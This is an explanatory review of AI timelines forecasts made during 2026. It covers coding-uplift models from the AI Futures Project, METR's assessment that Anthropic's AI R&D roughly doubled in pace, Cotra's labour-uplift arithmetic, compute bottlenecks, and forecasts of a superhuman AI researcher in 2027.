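In the spring, the AI Futures Project still relied mainly on time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier. They now estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

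A forecast that depends on such choices is fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In August the forecasters switched to a method based mainly on coding uplift. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain it with a simple version with three inputs: today's uplift, how fast it is growing, and the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference.

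Kokotajlo's median for current uplift was 2x, and he thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. Uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that growth takes 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The current level is the input most in dispute. METR's second experiment gave 1.04x for new developers and about 1.2x for returning ones, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff reported 4x. With his other two inputs unchanged, the dates are:

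| Current coding uplift | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 | autumn 2027 |

The difference between 1.2x and 4x therefore changes the forecast date by about 20 months. Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months. If the doubling time is ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's date moves from May 2028 to early 2030.

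### Growth rates from biased surveys

The evidence for the doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. Because Mythos was above the long-term trend in capabilities, Lifland and colleagues adjust the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

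Kokotajlo accepts that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't matter much for the growth rate unless the bias has been increasing. Whether he is right depends on the form of the bias. If staff always report double the true benefit, true uplift minus one rose from 0.125 to 1.5, which is the same twelvefold increase they reported. If they instead overstate their speed by a constant factor of 1.2, it rose 56-fold, from 0.04 to 2.33, so true growth was faster than reported. With the factor of 1.5 from METR's first trial, the earlier answer becomes a slowdown, so there is no doubling time to calculate.

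The bias may also have grown. As AI makes minor tasks easier, people do more of them, which can lead them to overestimate the increase in the value of their work by a larger margin. If the earlier 1.25x was correct but the true figure in April was 2x, uplift minus one doubled every 3.5 months instead of every two. The two surveys also covered different people. The 1.25x is a median from a group chosen from among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x is an average over a broader group.

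Other self-reports suggest slower growth. The answers to METR's survey imply that uplift minus one doubled about every seven months between March 2025 and March 2026, which would put Kokotajlo's Automated Coder in early 2029. The same respondents expected it to double only every 20 months over the following year. They estimated the value of all their work instead of coding speed, so the comparison is loose. Still, a doubling time of five months looks like a reasonable guess with a wide range around it, and the surveys can't narrow that range much.

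A reader of the August update objected to the whole approach, because making human programmers faster, however much, doesn't show that AI can work without them. The reply under the AI Futures Project post was that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding, so uplift is a fair proxy for how much remains. This is plausible while the human work keeps shrinking. But if people must still decide what to build and check the results, uplift could level off well before 20x.

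### The August forecasts

The full model is less rigid than the simple one. It allows uplift to grow faster as AI speeds up research and approaches full automation of coding, which helps explain why Kokotajlo's final median is six months earlier than May 2028. It also combines the uplift method with two others, one based on time horizons and one on the revenue of the leading AI company. Lifland and colleagues gave these medians for the Automated Coder:

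| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% interval in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | none | none | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The August figures assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. Lifland's figure is later than the model's output, partly because his earlier model had turned out too optimistic and partly because he thinks a shortage of training data could slow progress.

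Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. That agreement is weaker support than it appears, since he chose the inputs for each method. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Revenue can also rise without better AI, for example if companies sell more of their computing power to customers.

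The forecasters also compared actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. In April they judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August, 70% to 90% as fast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Uplift was further behind than most other measures, partly because the forecasters now believe AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. This lag makes the mid-2027 date doubtful, because the later events in AI 2027 depend on AI speeding up research, and a shortfall in uplift would slow them more than the average suggests.

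## From faster coders to faster AI progress: the evidence of late 2026

The forecasts of August 2026 used how much AI speeds up individual people to estimate how fast AI itself would improve. That autumn, METR tried to measure the improvement directly, inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's recent pace of progress with its earlier pace.

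Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

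METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. It also guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

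### How METR got a factor of two

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. Scores therefore rose about as much in one year as they would have in two at the old rate. Unlike hours of work, AECI points are not a natural unit, so "twice as fast" is only meaningful if a point represents about the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale.

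The result also depends on which models the analysis includes and how it treats the benchmarks. METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that unreleased models make a difference. Using public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old pace. Adding the latest internal models makes that argument hard to maintain and raises the estimate to 1.9x, from an earlier 1.7x.

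A smaller jump is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Anthropic's earlier ones, so some of its gain could be a one-off benefit of size.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make its later acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide.

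Readers can check little of the argument beyond this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. This included METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Even those who saw the removed material could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way. The public evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but accepting the 80% figure requires trusting METR's judgement. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is some reassurance.

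METR also had access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but accepted that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

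The difference between "almost two" and "two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR had complained that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation in its previous risk report.

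### Reasoning models as a rival explanation

AI progress had sped up once before, when AI agents were still too weak to be the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later results. Three measures showed a clear acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. The best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. Other accelerating curves also fitted some measures well.

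The fourth measure, a set of machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the work companies have been training them to do. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success).

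In a reply to METR posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist uses this history to make a strong case against METR's interpretation. The 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

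This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes other developers, since those developers' earlier record already contains OpenAI's acceleration. OpenAI kept up its faster rate after 2024, when coding agents could have contributed little. This counts against the common reply that improvements get harder to find, so Anthropic would need ever more help from AI to maintain a doubled pace.

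METR agrees that factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but disagrees about why progress is still fast a year later. It saw Anthropic's internal reinforcement learning data and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration. That is a good reason to doubt that a late start on reasoning models fully explains the current pace, though outsiders can't judge how good without seeing the same data. The next year of scores should help, because a late start predicts a steady new rate of progress, whereas growing help from AI predicts a rate that keeps rising.

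### From pace back to labour

If AI did double Anthropic's pace of progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

She begins by separating progress into better algorithms and more training compute. Since compute is not growing faster than before, better algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. If a is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms and m is how much faster algorithms now improve, then:

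pace of progress = (1 − a) + a × m

For a pace of 2x, m is 3 if algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra also estimates 2.5x to 3x, but she widens the range to 2x to 3x because the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If compute stays on its old path, labour uplift must be m squared, or 4x to 9x.

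Cotra's last adjustment is for improvements getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so the uplift from AI must keep rising to maintain the new pace. After several months, she thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10x, which she compares to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x from the company's internal models.

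The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because squaring magnifies any error in the pace. If algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, and before any allowance for harder ideas, Cotra's method gives:

| Pace of progress due to AI | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's range) | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x (all developers included) | 1.8x | 3.2x |
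| 1.7x (about 80% of the acceleration) | 2.4x | 5.8x |
| 2x (METR's central estimate) | 3x | 9x |
| 3x (high end of METR's range) | 5x | 25x |

Almost any staff answer between 3x and 25x would have agreed with some figure that METR considers plausible. How labour uplift converts into faster progress is also disputed. In April, Anthropic thought it would take a labour uplift of about 40x to double its pace, and on that view 12x is far too little.

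Still, the result is evidence about how much staff might be misjudging their own speed. Dividing 12x by 1.5, the factor by which developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated theirs, gives 8x, which is well within Cotra's range. The larger correction, which adds 39 percentage points to the time people believe they need, turns 12x into 2.1x, too little to double the pace unless labour matters far more than compute. So if METR is right about the pace and its cause, staff are correct that AI speeds them up several times over, though this doesn't show that they can distinguish 12x from 5x.

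METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct test of a narrower question. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave both groups eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

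This design avoids the missing data that undermined METR's second experiment, because everyone worked with AI and nobody could choose which tasks to include. But the 1.8x speedup from Fable 5 is relative to Opus 4.6, not to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as working without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gave 3x, Fable 5 gives 5.4x. The pilot is therefore evidence that uplift is growing, at least on a task scored by time, but it doesn't show how large the total uplift is.

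### Experiment compute and the intelligence explosion

The usual objection to forecasts of explosive progress is that experiment compute will hold researchers back however fast they work. How strongly METR's result counts against this depends on how well extra labour can stand in for compute. That is again an elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between labour and compute rather than between code and other work. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, L is labour uplift, and compute stays on its old path, algorithmic progress speeds up by:

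m = [½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½]^(σ/(σ−1))

Cotra's square-root rule is the special case where σ approaches one. When σ is below one, m has a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)) that no amount of labour can break. The labour uplift needed rises quickly near that ceiling:

| Algorithmic progress | σ = 1 | σ = 0.7 (ceiling 5x) | σ = 0.5 (ceiling 2x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x | 5.4x | out of reach |
| 2.5x | 6.3x | 12x | out of reach |
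| 3x | 9x | 26x | out of reach |

If AI labour really did make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, σ can't be as low as 0.5. It could easily be 0.7, in which case Anthropic has already used up much of the available speedup. This inference also assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than usual, but METR's public conclusion covers only training compute. If experiment compute had been twice its normal level, a labour uplift of only 3.1x would have been enough to produce the same 2.5x under Cotra's rule.

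Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, reaches a similar position in *Updates from METR report* (2026). People were concluding both that AI will soon automate AI research and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson considers the two conclusions separately. He updates strongly towards early automation, because AI already seems to speed up research much more than he had expected and is improving faster. He updates only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, and explains why by following the feedback loop through three stages.

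In the first step of the loop, better AI models supply more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because about two years' worth of progress on the capability index seems to have added a great deal of labour.

Extra labour must then produce more total research effort despite limited compute. Davidson has changed his mind only slightly on this. In his first version, on November 12, he wrote that the doubling ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme of them. He had always thought it more plausible that compute would become a constraint later, at several times today's pace, which Anthropic hasn't yet tested. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers would need more compute to benefit from them. METR saw no evidence of significant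 bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident.

Finally, more research effort must produce better models. Davidson thinks this link is a little stronger than he previously believed, since some of the recent progress came from improvements being easier to find than before. If AI supplied little extra labour, as sceptics suspect, and neither hiring nor experiment compute jumped, then research effort must yield more progress than expected, which also makes an explosion more likely.

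AI progress can accelerate without the acceleration sustaining itself, and Davidson thinks either outcome is still possible. In September, before METR's report, the technologist Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's finding weakens the second claim, though a single doubling is still far from runaway acceleration.

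*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time per loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress can still be faster than exponential without meeting that condition.

### The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's assessment, all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. Roughly, if a company had to choose between using only this AI and using the world's best human researchers without AI, it would choose the AI. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, which in August Lifland had expected in January 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will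 arrive before 2028.

They take METR's figures to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive they had, gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

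| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
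| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These six methods are not independent, because most depend on data from Anthropic and several on METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. The date from Davidson's model also assumes that better software alone can produce an intelligence explosion, which he considers uncertain.

The February date is especially fragile. It comes from simulated runs to which the model had given very low probability, and one possible explanation is that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but reached no firm conclusion. When they kept only the runs in which AI's contribution was also 1.2x in May, the predicted arrival moved later, because those runs had slower growth than most of the runs that matched November alone.

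All the forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters want one and consider it urgent. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in September, while METR was still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the industry to slow down. The 2027 date is therefore a forecast of what companies could build if they did not deliberately slow down.

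Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the forecasters are moving in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. A small change in the estimated acceleration can shift the forecast date substantially. Much of what METR found was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said.

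METR's latest capability tests support the fast trend on tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the updated tests include tasks that take people far longer than the original tasks did, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

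Choosing what to research is harder to score, and AI does worse at it. Newsroom America also describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models were worse than humans at rating philosophical arguments. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. A superhuman AI researcher would need to do such work better than the people who judged it.
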